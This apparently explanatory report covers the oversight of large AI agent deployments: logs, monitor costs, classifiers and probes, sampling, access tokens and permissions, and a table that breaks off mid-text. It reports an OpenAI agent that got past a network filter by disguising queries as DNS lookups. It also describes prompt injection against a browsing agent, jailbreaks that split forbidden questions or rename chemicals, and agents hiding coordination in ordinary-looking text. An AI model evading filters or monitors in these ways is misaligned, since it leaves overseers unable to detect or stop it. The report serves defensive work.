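# Central and distributed control of large AI deployments, and the administration that oversight requires

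## What does it mean to control a large AI deployment?

A large AI deployment is a set of AI systems, often thousands, that an organisation runs at the same time on one or a few trained models. Companies use them to write software, process documents, serve customers and do research. Controlling a deployment means knowing what the systems are doing, limiting what they can reach, and being able to stop them. The developer, the company that trained the model, may hold all of these powers, but it often shares them with the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, and with the owners of the computers that the systems act on. Companies, and any government that wants assurance about systems it does not run, face the practical question of how much of this work needs a central administration and how much is better done close to the running system.

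### Weights, instances and agents

The AI model behind a chatbot is essentially a file containing billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. A developer usually has many such files, because it saves a version of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals during training.

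To run the model, the developer loads the file from disk into the memory of a group of chips, where a program called an inference engine feeds in text and computes the model's output. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. Both inference and training require compute, meaning chips and machine time.

An instance is, loosely, one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context, which contains the instructions, the working material and the history of the job so far. Instances don't each load their own weights. One loaded set can serve a great many instances at once, because the engine takes in requests from all of them, computes the answers in batches and sends each answer back to where its request came from. Two instances on the same weights differ only in their context and the software around them.

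An agent is an instance with tools, so it can act as well as answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, and repeats. The program that runs this loop, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input. It can also include checkpoints where an action waits for approval.

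Suppose an agent is asked to fix a software bug. The harness sends the task to the model, which outputs a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the context, and sends the whole context back to the model. The model's next output is an edit, and the one after that is a command to run the tests. Each turn of the loop requires a new request to the model, so the agent cannot plan any further steps if its requests are refused.

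An organisation turns one set of weights into thousands of agents by starting the harness thousands of times, each time with a different task and different credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking for access. One agent may have a credential that lets it read a code library but not change it. Another can issue refunds, and a third can launch training runs on expensive chips. All three use the same weights, so their permissions depend on their credentials and on the systems that accept or refuse them, not on the weights.

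Shutting down an agent leaves the weights untouched, so anyone who holds them can immediately start another agent. Replacing the weights changes the behaviour of every agent that runs on them. Because all 30,000 agents run on the same weights, they also share any flaw that training has left in the model, whereas the faults of 30,000 human employees would vary from person to person.

### Where the weights run

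Who can control an agent depends first on whose machines run the model. There are three settings to keep apart.

In a developer's internal deployment, the developer is also the deployer. It owns or rents the chips, starts the agents, sets their tasks and issues their credentials. The agents that write code and run experiments inside AI companies work this way.

With a hosted model, customers use the model over a network while the weights stay with the developer or its cloud provider. A customer may type into an app or connect its own programs to the model through an API, an interface for software. Much of the unattended work happens through the API. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found automation patterns in 77% of business uses of the Claude API, compared with about half of uses of the Claude chat app. Every request still passes through the developer's or cloud provider's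 engine, which can record or refuse it. But the harness and the tools often sit with the customer. The developer then sees the model's output, such as a command to delete certain records, but learns whether the customer's system ran the command only if a later request includes the result.

When a model's weights run on other people's machines, users' requests don't pass through the developer. This is normal for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and it would also be true of stolen weights. Any control lies with whoever runs the copy, and with the owners of the chips it runs on and the systems it interacts with.

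### The four administrative tasks

Behind the word "control" there is rather ordinary office work, and it comes down to four tasks.

- **Recording what instances do.** The basic tool is the log, a time-stamped record of what an instance was asked, produced and did. Because nobody can read all the logs of a large deployment, companies use monitors: programs, often other models, that read logs or live activity and flag what looks wrong.
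- **Deciding what each instance may reach.** Someone has to choose which files, networks, accounts and machines an agent can use. The choice may come in advance, through credentials, or at the moment of action. At Anthropic, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), every action of the agents on its main internal platform passes through a monitor before execution. In August 2026 that monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000.
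- **Stopping instances.** This may mean one agent, all the agents on one job, or everything that runs on a given model.
- **Having people who judge and act.** Someone must decide whether a flagged action was a fault, whom to tell and what may start again. Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human being.

The tasks need separate treatment because one can work while another fails. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got round the company's network filter by disguising questions to an outside chatbot as DNS queries, the routine look-ups computers use to find each other's addresses. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA* reports that the alert reached OpenAI's staff within fifteen minutes, but they took two and a half hours to shut the experiment down. The limit on the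 agent's reach had failed and detection had worked reasonably well, but the shutdown was slow, and a better monitor would have done little to speed it up.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that even an agent confined to a closed environment needs monitoring, because such limits work only against failures that somebody has predicted. The September incident supports them, since the agent found a path that OpenAI's filter did not cover. This does not mean that monitoring can replace limits. Srikumar and Nguyen also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it, and logs could not undo the exposure.

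The human task is the hardest to give to a general-purpose control office, because it requires knowledge of the work. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank uses agents to take on new clients, and a monitor flags a possible breach of the rules. A reviewer must then decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. The reviewer needs to know banking, and an engineer at the company that trained the model usually lacks that knowledge.

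### Central, mixed and distributed control

Control is central when one body sees the records, sets the permissions, can stop any instance, and has its own staff to judge the cases that come up. It is distributed when different teams, deployers, outside bodies or the systems that agents act on divide these powers, and nobody holds any of them for the whole deployment. It is mixed when one body holds some of the powers across all the agents and others hold the rest. The table gives a typical example of each.

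| Task | Central: a developer's internal agents | Mixed: a bank's agents on a hosted model | Distributed: an open-weight model at many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The developer logs both requests and actions | The developer logs requests; the bank logs what its own systems did | Each firm keeps its own logs, or keeps none |
| Deciding reach | The developer issues all credentials | The bank decides which of its systems the agents may use | Each firm decides for its own agents |
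| Stopping | The developer can stop any agent | The bank can stop its agents; the developer can cut off the bank | Each firm can stop only its own agents |
| Judging and acting | The developer's staff | The bank's staff on banking matters, the developer's on misuse of the model | Each firm's staff, if it has any for the purpose |

Products already on sale are designed for the mixed arrangement. OpenAI lets a customer organisation group its users, define roles and set permissions for each project. These permissions govern the use of OpenAI's platform, while the bank's own systems determine which of its databases an agent may open. To stop an agent, a customer of DigitalOcean, a cloud company, can delete it by its unique identifier, using either a control panel or a program.

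The main drawback of mixed control is that it fragments the records. In the case of the bank, Srikumar and Nguyen point out that several parties hold data about what the agents did and do not share it. Even if each party records its own part properly, nobody can reconstruct the whole event.

A developer may lack central control over its internal agents even though it owns everything, because researchers write their own experiments and keep changing the code. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI regards its research work as decentralised for this reason, and its customer-facing systems as more centralised. The company announced Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job connected to it, only in November 2026. For the single task of stopping, then, OpenAI's public products had the more central arrangement.

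The four tasks can also be divided among different parties. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). This would let outsiders see the records without necessarily letting them set permissions or stop an agent.

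Reid and colleagues classify deployments differently, by how much governance is shared among the agents that interact. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. In open environments, agents work across the public internet with no central authority. This classification does not depend on where the model's weights are held. A bank whose agents deal only with one another is in the singular tier, even though control over them is mixed if the model is hosted.

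The opposite mismatch is more worrying. Internal agents can leave the singular tier without anyone deciding that they should. Clubic reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Once agents reach a third party's computers, controlling them depends partly on that party's logs and passwords, whether or not the developer planned for it.

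### The present scale

In August 2026, Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment, according to a September company statement reported by Mint. The figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and those run by its customers.

Hosted models reach far more people. In August 2026 OpenAI claimed more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. Earlier, when ChatGPT had some 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a minute. These figures don't include the number of agents, which is hard to infer because a user may ask one question a week while a business runs a thousand agents around the clock. If one user in a thousand had one agent at work at a given moment, there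 would be a million agents running, more than thirty times the number on Anthropic's platform.

To estimate the resources that oversight requires, suppose that a developer runs 30,000 agents, that each takes one action every 30 seconds, and that each action needs one request to the model. Together they take 30,000 ÷ 30 = 1,000 actions a second. That is 86.4 million actions a day, or 2,880 for each agent.

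The number of agents comes from Anthropic's statement. The rate is an assumption, and Anthropic's other figures allow only a rough check on it. The company analysed more than one billion agent decisions from August. One billion decisions spread over 31 days and 30,000 agents would be about one per agent every 80 seconds. The assumed rate would give about 2.7 billion in the month, so it may be too high by a factor of up to 2.7. It may also be about right, because "more than one billion" sets no upper limit and a "decision" in Anthropic's count may not be the same as one action.

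Real agents are also less regular than these. One may wait an hour for a test to finish and then take twenty actions in a minute, and some need several requests to the model before they act. Peaks will therefore exceed 1,000 a second. Although 30,000 agents are at work at any one moment, others start as they finish, so the number that need a task, a credential and a log over a day can be many times larger.

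## What must be recorded, and what does it cost to keep and read the records?

Suppose one of the 30,000 agents is assigned to fix a fault in a billing program and deletes invoices from the live database instead of a test copy. The company notices an hour later. By then the agents have taken another 3.6 million actions, the agent that deleted the invoices has finished its job and shut down, and the staff repairing the damage have only the logs to work from.

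The logs will help only if each entry contains enough information to reconstruct an action without relying on the agent that took it. The table lists the fields each entry needs, what they might contain in this case, and the question each field helps answer.

| Field | In the billing case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | Agent 7f3a, started by agent 19c2 | Which agent did this, and which others belong to the same job? |
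| Responsible person or organisation | The head of the billing team | Who set the task and must answer for it? |
| Model version | The weights released on 3 September | Which other agents may have the same fault? |
| Input | The bug report and the files the agent had read | Did the agent misread its task, or did somebody mislead it? |
| Tool call | A command to delete records | What did the agent try to do? |
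| Data touched | 4,100 invoices in the live database | What needs restoring, and whom must the company tell? |
| Result | The database accepted the command | Did the attempt succeed? |
| Time | 14:02:07 | What happened just before and after, here and in other systems? |

The input field should record everything the agent read, not only the user's request. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how text hidden in a web page directed Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details. A log containing only the user's instruction would omit the text that caused this.

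Recording only the model version leaves a similar gap. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that editing a tool description that the model reads can change an agent's behaviour, even though the code and version numbers stay the same. The entry therefore needs the versions of the weights, instructions and tool descriptions.

### Telling one instance from another

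Current proposals for agent records go back largely to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which proposed three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction and perhaps which one, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) argued for identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session. It compared them to identifying a particular Boeing 747, because crash investigators need to know which aircraft it was as well as which type.

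*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance by its user, history, tools and memory, and likens its identifier to the process number that an operating system gives each running program. The comparison fits the billing case well, because a log that names only the shared model leaves 30,000 instances that could be responsible. The company can't rely on hardware records to tell instances apart, because many of them share the same chips. Internet addresses change, and several users can share one. An access token for a particular service identifies the agent only at that service.

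Agents can also start other agents. An agent could split a harmful task into pieces that look innocent separately and give each piece to a helper. If each instance's identifier records which agent started it, investigators can trace the pieces back to their origin, and staff who stop the original agent can find its helpers too. In 2024 Chan and colleagues noted that there was no method for detecting when an agent had created another. This is easier for a developer with central control, because its own harness can assign the identifier when it starts an instance.

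People cannot assign identifiers by hand at this scale. An instance may exist for only one task, and Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if a person must register each instance first, people will skip registration or run their agents outside the system. A common shortcut is to let an agent use an employee's credentials, but every later log then attributes the agent's actions to the employee.

Someone must decide whom to record as the responsible person, because no technical system can work it out. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that today's protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each agent to a person through an identifier that works like a car's number plate. Everyone can see the number, but only authorised bodies may look up the owner's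 name in the register. They add that the identifiers need cryptographic protection against forgery and could still be stolen.

### Why a company's own log is weak evidence

Under ordinary logging, a company writes and stores the record of its own conduct and decides which parts to show. Oswal and Cadeddu think this is good enough for finding faults but not for settling disputes. If a company claims that its control system blocked a payment, its proof is a file that it could have edited. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent can write to the machine that stores its log.

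Their remedy is a ledger that outsiders can check. A program computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The next entry includes this hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. The system also signs each entry with a secret key. A customer can export the ledger and check it with an independent program, without the vendor's help.

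Tampering is still possible. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator who controls both the database and the signing could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again, and only somebody with an earlier copy would notice. A regulator could detect this by collecting only the latest hash from the developer every day, a string of perhaps 64 characters that reveals nothing about the log's contents. If the regulator later inspected the log, it could tell whether the developer had changed any entry written before the last hash it collected.

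An intact chain can still be incomplete, because an action that was never logged leaves no broken link. Verification can also fail. While Oswal and Cadeddu were building their system, one of its verifiers checked nothing for fifty days, though its status showed as ready the whole time.

A single chain also limits how fast entries can be recorded, because each entry needs the hash of the one before. If writing and signing an entry took 5 milliseconds, one chain could absorb 200 entries a second, a fifth of what the 30,000 agents produce. Oswal and Cadeddu place the entry in a secure queue, let the agent go ahead, and sign the entry soon afterwards, which leaves a short interval in which somebody could alter it unnoticed. They work for Aurite AI, which develops this kind of software. Their system runs in a few private pilots, and they report no measured results.

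### The cost of storing and the cost of reading

If an average log entry is 10 kB, or about 2,500 tokens of text, the 86.4 million actions a day produce 864 GB of logs a day, or about 158 TB in six months. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, storing six months of logs costs about $4,000 a month, or $130 a day. Backup copies and a search index might multiply that by ten, but it would still be a small expense for a company that can afford to run 30,000 agents.

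Logging each request in full, including its context, would cost more. An agent with 400 kB of context would add 400 kB to the log per action, forty times the assumed amount. Storing only what is new since the last turn, with a pointer to the previous entry, is enough.

Reading the records costs far more than keeping them. A monitor that reads 2,500 tokens per action must process 216 billion tokens a day, or 2.5 million a second. At $2 per million tokens, an assumed price for a capable model, this costs $432,000 a day, or $14.40 per agent. A small model at $0.10 per million tokens would read the same logs for $21,600 a day, but would presumably judge them less accurately. The company can also have the small model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to the capable one.

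| What the company does with the logs | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Stores six months of them | about $130 |
| Has the capable monitor read everything | $432,000 |
| Has the small monitor read everything | $21,600 |
| Has the small monitor read everything and the capable one read 1% | about $26,000 |

The estimates leave out the monitors' own output. If the agents act less often than assumed, storage and reading both become cheaper in the same proportion, so the ratio between their costs doesn't change. Srikumar and Nguyen call it impractical for a bank to retain and process a record of every step its agents take, and they advise companies to log less. On these figures, the obstacle is processing the records, so a company could keep every entry, read a selection as the agents work, and go back to the rest after an incident.

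### Checking in two stages

Anthropic uses the combined method on real traffic. It has trained classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless, to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The classifiers look for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the newer system would add roughly 1% if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0.

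Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they achieved this. They first placed a small classifier in front of a larger one, to which it passed about 10% of the traffic. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because a flag led to a second look rather than a refusal. But the small classifier had to read all the traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the system's total cost.

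So they replaced it with a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes millions of intermediate numbers that the engine normally discards. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. In an illustration with Google's open-weight model Gemma 3, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that such probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

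During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The system used 3.5% as much computation as the earlier generation, which had an overhead of 23.7%. Its own overhead was therefore about 0.8%, consistent with the figure of roughly 1%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a 2001 program for finding objects in images, which rejected most candidates with a test that needed little computation and ran more demanding tests only on the rest. The savings depend heavily on the share of cases that the first test passes on. If the small monitor in the 30,000-agent example escalated 5.5% of actions instead of 1%, the daily cost would rise from $26,000 to about $45,000. Replacing that monitor with a probe that also escalated 5.5% would lower the cost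 to about $24,000.

Only the party that runs the model can use a probe, because the intermediate numbers never leave its machines. A bank whose agents run on a hosted model would have to pay for a separate monitor to read their output, or rely on the developer's checks. This one task is therefore cheaper to do where the model runs.

The saving may be smaller for agents in general. Anthropic's classifiers detect one fairly well-defined kind of misuse. A monitor for the billing agent must determine whether deleting 4,100 invoices was part of the job, which depends on the task, the database and perhaps the company's usual practices. A test that uses little compute may well have to pass on much more than 5.5%.

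### What sampling misses

A company can save still more by having the capable monitor read only a random 1% of actions, which costs $4,320 a day. Network engineers have long sampled traffic in a similar way. Srikumar and Nguyen mention NetFlow, a protocol that engineers may use to log one in every 1,000 packets.

Random samples are good for measuring how often something common happens. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. At the same rate, the 30,000 agents in the example would produce about 1,840 such actions a day, and a 1% sample would contain about 18 of them. That would be enough to notice within a week that the rate had doubled. But the other 1,820 or so would go unread, and the sample would miss a single catastrophic deletion 99 times out of 100.

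Sampling is also likely to miss harm that is spread over many steps. If an agent does damage through 20 separate actions, a 1% sample has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one of them. Even then, the monitor sees one step, which may look harmless. Testers recruited by Cunningham and colleagues exploited this kind of weakness. They scattered a forbidden question across several functions in a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, or had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer.

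Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by more than half but cost 50% more to run. The same trade-off applies to agents. A monitor that reads the ten previous actions along with each new one processes eleven times as many tokens as one that reads only the new action, unless it can reuse its earlier computations. Sampling whole jobs instead of single actions preserves context at no extra cost per token, but a 1% sample still misses 99% of the bad jobs.

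Some harms are visible only when the records of several agents are compared. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that collude to raise prices, where each agent's conduct looks normal but their prices move together. A monitor needs the instance identifiers to see which agents dealt with one another. Even with the identifiers, it may miss coordination, since Reid and colleagues list as a possible failure that agents coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

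Running a cheap check on every action avoids the risk that a random sample will miss a problem by chance, but the check consistently misses the kinds of problem it can't recognise, and those never reach the capable monitor. A company can measure how much is missed by also sending the capable monitor a small random sample of the actions that the cheap check passed. In the example, sending 0.1% of all actions would cost about $430 a day.

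Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring riskier deployments more closely. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. This is sensible as long as the company knows what each agent can access. An agent that summarises notes but can also access the payroll belongs in the higher-risk category.

### Records in several hands

In the example so far, one company holds all the records. But when a bank's agent running on a hosted model makes a payment, the developer, the bank and the payment service each keep their own log. The payment log shows the order the service received but not the reasoning behind it.

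Chan and colleagues note that the party running the model can see how a tool's answer affected the agent's later behaviour, while the tool's provider can better see the tool's own effects. To reconstruct the payment, an investigator has to match entries from all three logs, which is possible only if the entries carry the same instance identifier and the logs' clocks agree. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for such records, which companies can agree on without pooling their logs. It covers which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed.

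Divided records also let an investigator check one organization's log against another's. The payment service has no reason to protect the bank's reputation, so its log is better evidence of what the bank's agent did than the bank's own log. If the two disagree, the investigator at least knows which entries to examine.

### Privacy and the study of aggregate use

Keeping every entry may be cheap, but agents' logs are full of other people's information, such as the credit histories of a bank's clients. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents could amount to information about their users, which governments or companies could abuse for surveillance. In their later paper, they add that leaked records could show attackers which agents are worth attacking.

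Many business customers do not want a provider to store their material. In 2024 some cloud companies offered contracts without logging, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Real-time monitoring is still possible under such a contract, because a monitor can read an action, flag it or let it pass, and then discard the text. But if someone discovers harm a week later, the provider has no record to examine, and investigators must rely on the customer's logs.

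Overseers can keep useful records without storing everything about everyone. *Visibility into AI Agents* distinguishes access to totals, to records without names and to records that identify people, and suggests that investigators should have to justify each request for the last kind. It cites the CFTC, the American regulator of derivatives markets, which collects identifying information only on traders whose volume exceeds a threshold. When an agent attempts a type of action that Oswal and Cadeddu's system does not recognize, the system stores the names of the fields in the request, such as "recipient" or "amount", but not the values, because nobody has yet decided which of them are sensitive.

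Analysts can answer questions about general use without reading individual records. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic uses to study conversations in bulk. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information before analysts see the rest. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. In a test on about 19,500 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

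Clio can reveal patterns that a monitor would miss if it read one conversation at a time. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned them. But Clio can't replace the logs, because it discards small groups and is therefore unsuited to finding a single agent that has deleted a database. The published study also left out business and API customers, although Anthropic's later Economic Index covers the API.

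Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues relied on tests, including an audit of 5,000 conversations in which no group description contained private data. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might still extract private information from Clio's output.

### Logging duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems, which include certain uses in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Under Article 12, providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must build in automatic logging (explained in the unofficial guide agentliability-eu.pages.dev). Article 19 requires them to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Article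 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety rules. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date.

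The duties will apply to only some agents. They would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but usually not one that fixes software. Most of the 30,000 agents in the example could therefore run without logs under these three articles. The retention rules cover only the logs that each party controls, and do not require a provider and a deployer to combine their records.

Six months may be too short even for the systems that the Act covers. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff. Its bias would be hard to notice until someone examined its choices over a long period. If noticing the bias took a year, a company that kept each log for only the minimum six months would already have deleted the first half.

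## Who decides what each instance may reach?

The billing agent could delete 4,100 invoices only because the live database accepted its command. Logs help the company repair the damage, but a credential that worked only on the test copy would have prevented it. Access management means deciding which systems each person or program may use, what they may do there, and for how long.

### Identity, credentials and permissions

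An identity is a name or number that refers to one person or program, such as 7f3a for the billing agent. Since any program could claim to be 7f3a, the agent also needs a credential to prove its identity. Permissions are rules about what an identity may do, such as a rule that 7f3a may delete records in the test database. When the agent sends a command, the database checks the credential first and then the permission, so it can refuse a command even after the agent has proved its identity.

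Many credentials are tokens, short pieces of data that an identity service signs with a secret key. The database can check the signature with a matching public key, without contacting the service. Each token has an expiry time, after which systems should reject it. If a thief copies the token before then, the company has to revoke it, or declare it invalid early. Expiry is simpler than revocation because a system can read the expiry time from the token but has to get notice of a revocation from another source.

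Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code and list the systems it calls, but an agent's actions are chosen by a model while the agent runs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can establish least privilege for an agent when it can't fully predict which actions the agent will need to take, but they don't answer the question.

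### Why systems built for employees fit agents badly

A company usually opens an account when an employee joins, changes its permissions when the employee moves to another role, and closes it when the employee leaves. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that agents have no such life cycle. A harness can start an agent in seconds and end it ten minutes later, with no manager to request the account and no leaving date to signal when it should be closed.

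According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), older systems also assume broad roles and one login per session. That is reasonable for an employee, whose work will probably stay much the same from one hour to the next, but an agent may read a malicious web page a minute after logging in and follow its instructions under the same login.

The quickest way around these difficulties is to lend the agent a person's credentials, but this makes the logs misleading. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST in March that this was the most pressing threat, and gave examples from private equity and insurance. The agent also gains access to everything the person can reach, and the company can't revoke that access without also locking out the employee. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that installing an agent on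 an employee's computer can have the same effect, because the agent may run under the employee's local account.

Another shortcut is a fixed API key that works for months. Anyone who finds the key can use it, often for everything the service offers. NIST notes that such keys are often unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Even a token that lasts 15 minutes may last too long. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, imagines 100 agents that finish each task in 2 minutes, leaving a token that a thief could use for another 13 minutes. At 1,000 tasks per agent, it calculates 21,666 hours of needless exposure a day, but an agent has time for only 720 such tasks a day, which reduces the total to 15,600 hours. With the same timings, the 30,000 agents would finish 15,000 tasks a minute, and about 195,000 tokens from finished tasks would be usable at any moment.

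A company can avoid most of this by ending each token when its task ends, or by issuing tokens that last a few minutes and renewing them while the agent works. Renewing 30,000 tokens every five minutes means issuing 100 a second, which is a modest load for an identity service.

### Why permission to use a payment system is too coarse

Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a rule letting an agent reach the payment service does not specify which payments it may make. Companies can tolerate such broad permissions for clerks because a clerk is trained, fears dismissal and can make only so many payments in a day. An agent could make 2,880 payments a day at the rate assumed for the 30,000, and it might follow instructions in a customer's email.

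A more useful rule would let the agent refund up to €100, only to the card used for the original payment, only for an order with an open complaint, and no more than 20 times a day. Every part of the rule is needed. Without the daily limit, for instance, the agent could pay out €288,000 a day in refunds of no more than €100 each.

OAuth, the standard many services use to grant one another limited access, now has an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry details such as the amount and card for a refund. A rule can check those details but not whether the customer deserves the refund, so the company still needs a monitor or a person to judge that.

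Nobody can write rules in advance for every action a model might choose. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any action that lacks a definition and shows the refusal to an operator, who decides whether to define the action. They also advise against putting the check inside the agent's own program, because the team that maintains the agent could then change both together, under the same pressure to get the work done.

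### One refund, step by step

Suppose a clerk who may refund any customer up to €5,000 asks an agent to return €80 that a customer paid twice. With the standards NIST recommends, the request could proceed as follows.

1. The clerk assigns the task, and the harness starts an instance with its own identifier.
2. An identity service inspects the running program, the machine it is on and the account it runs under. The agent can't choose these facts for itself. The service then issues a credential that lasts ten minutes. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying programs, supports this step.
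3. An authorisation service compares the clerk's permissions, the agent's own limits and the details of the task. It issues a token for one refund of at most €80, on this order, to the original card.
4. The agent sends its request to the payment system with the token, and signs the request with a private key. A thief who had copied only the token could not produce the signature.
5. The payment system checks the signatures, the expiry time, the order, the amount and the card, and refuses the request if any of them is wrong.
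6. The payment system makes the refund and logs it under both names, as agent 7f3a acting for the clerk.

The token covers only what the clerk, the agent and the task all have permission for. If the customer's email contained hidden text telling the agent to send €5,000 to another account, the agent might try, but the payment system would reject the transfer. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which somebody without permission tricks a program that has it into acting for them. The token doesn't help if the customer lied about paying twice, because the refund would still follow every rule.

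If the agent hands part of the job to a helper, a specification called Transaction Tokens lets it pass on the original limits with the task, so that each helper receives the same permissions or fewer.

The company could also ask the clerk to approve every action. NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start to click "allow" without reading them, and compares this to attacks that send login prompts until the victim gives in. Approving a plan once, before the agent starts, interrupts the clerk less, and the payment system can then enforce the plan.

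### Central registries and decentralised identity

The refund depends on somebody vouching for the agent. Within one company, a central registry can serve this purpose by listing every agent, the person responsible for it and its current credentials. When an employee leaves or a model version turns out to be faulty, staff can look up the affected agents and revoke their access in one place.

A central service is also a valuable target. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Short expiry times would not have helped much, because whoever holds the signing key can make new tokens. The company therefore has to guard the key far more closely than any single token, and it can limit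 the damage by using different keys for different systems.

A registry is also incomplete if employees start agents without telling anyone. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest comparing several sources, such as program code, lists of running software and records of issued credentials. They worry most about a running program that holds a credential but appears in no code. They have a scanning tool but have not yet connected it to their running system.

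Advocates of decentralised identity want agents to prove who they are without a central provider. In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whoever sets up an agent creates a public and a private key, then publishes an identifier with the public key on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. Issuers then sign statements about the agent, such as which model it uses and which tools it can operate. To check the agent, another agent sends it a random number, and it returns the number and the statements, signed with its private key. Because the number is new each time, an impostor can't replay an old answer.

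This still requires trusted authorities, since every verifier keeps a list of the issuers it accepts. Xu and colleagues also assume that the issuers and whoever sets up the agent behave correctly. A signed statement that an agent can operate a payment tool doesn't oblige the bank to let the agent make a payment.

Xu and colleagues argue that a central service would become a bottleneck with very many agents. This isn't convincing for a single developer, because its systems can check signed tokens without contacting the issuer. On a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, their own method took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. If each of the 30,000 agents were replaced after an hour, the developer would have to register 720,000 instances a day, which would cost $72,000 even at ten cents each. Decentralised identity makes more sense when agents from different organisations meet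 and share no registry.

### Rules written by the owners of each system

A company can keep identities in one place and still let different teams decide what the agents may do. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a system. Its agents help run a major cloud provider's network across hundreds of data centres, where one wrongly configured device can cause a regional outage.

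Each request carries a compound identity made up of a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and details such as the incident that prompted the work. The system checks that this identity is valid, then tests the request against five layers of permission, any of which can block it.

| Layer | What the system checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | May this user or agent enter at all? | Only members of a certain security group may |
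| Tool | May it use this tool? | It may query the network map but not the device controls |
| Function | May it perform this operation? | It may read a device's details but not change its settings |
| Parameter | Are these values acceptable? | It may not name a live environment |
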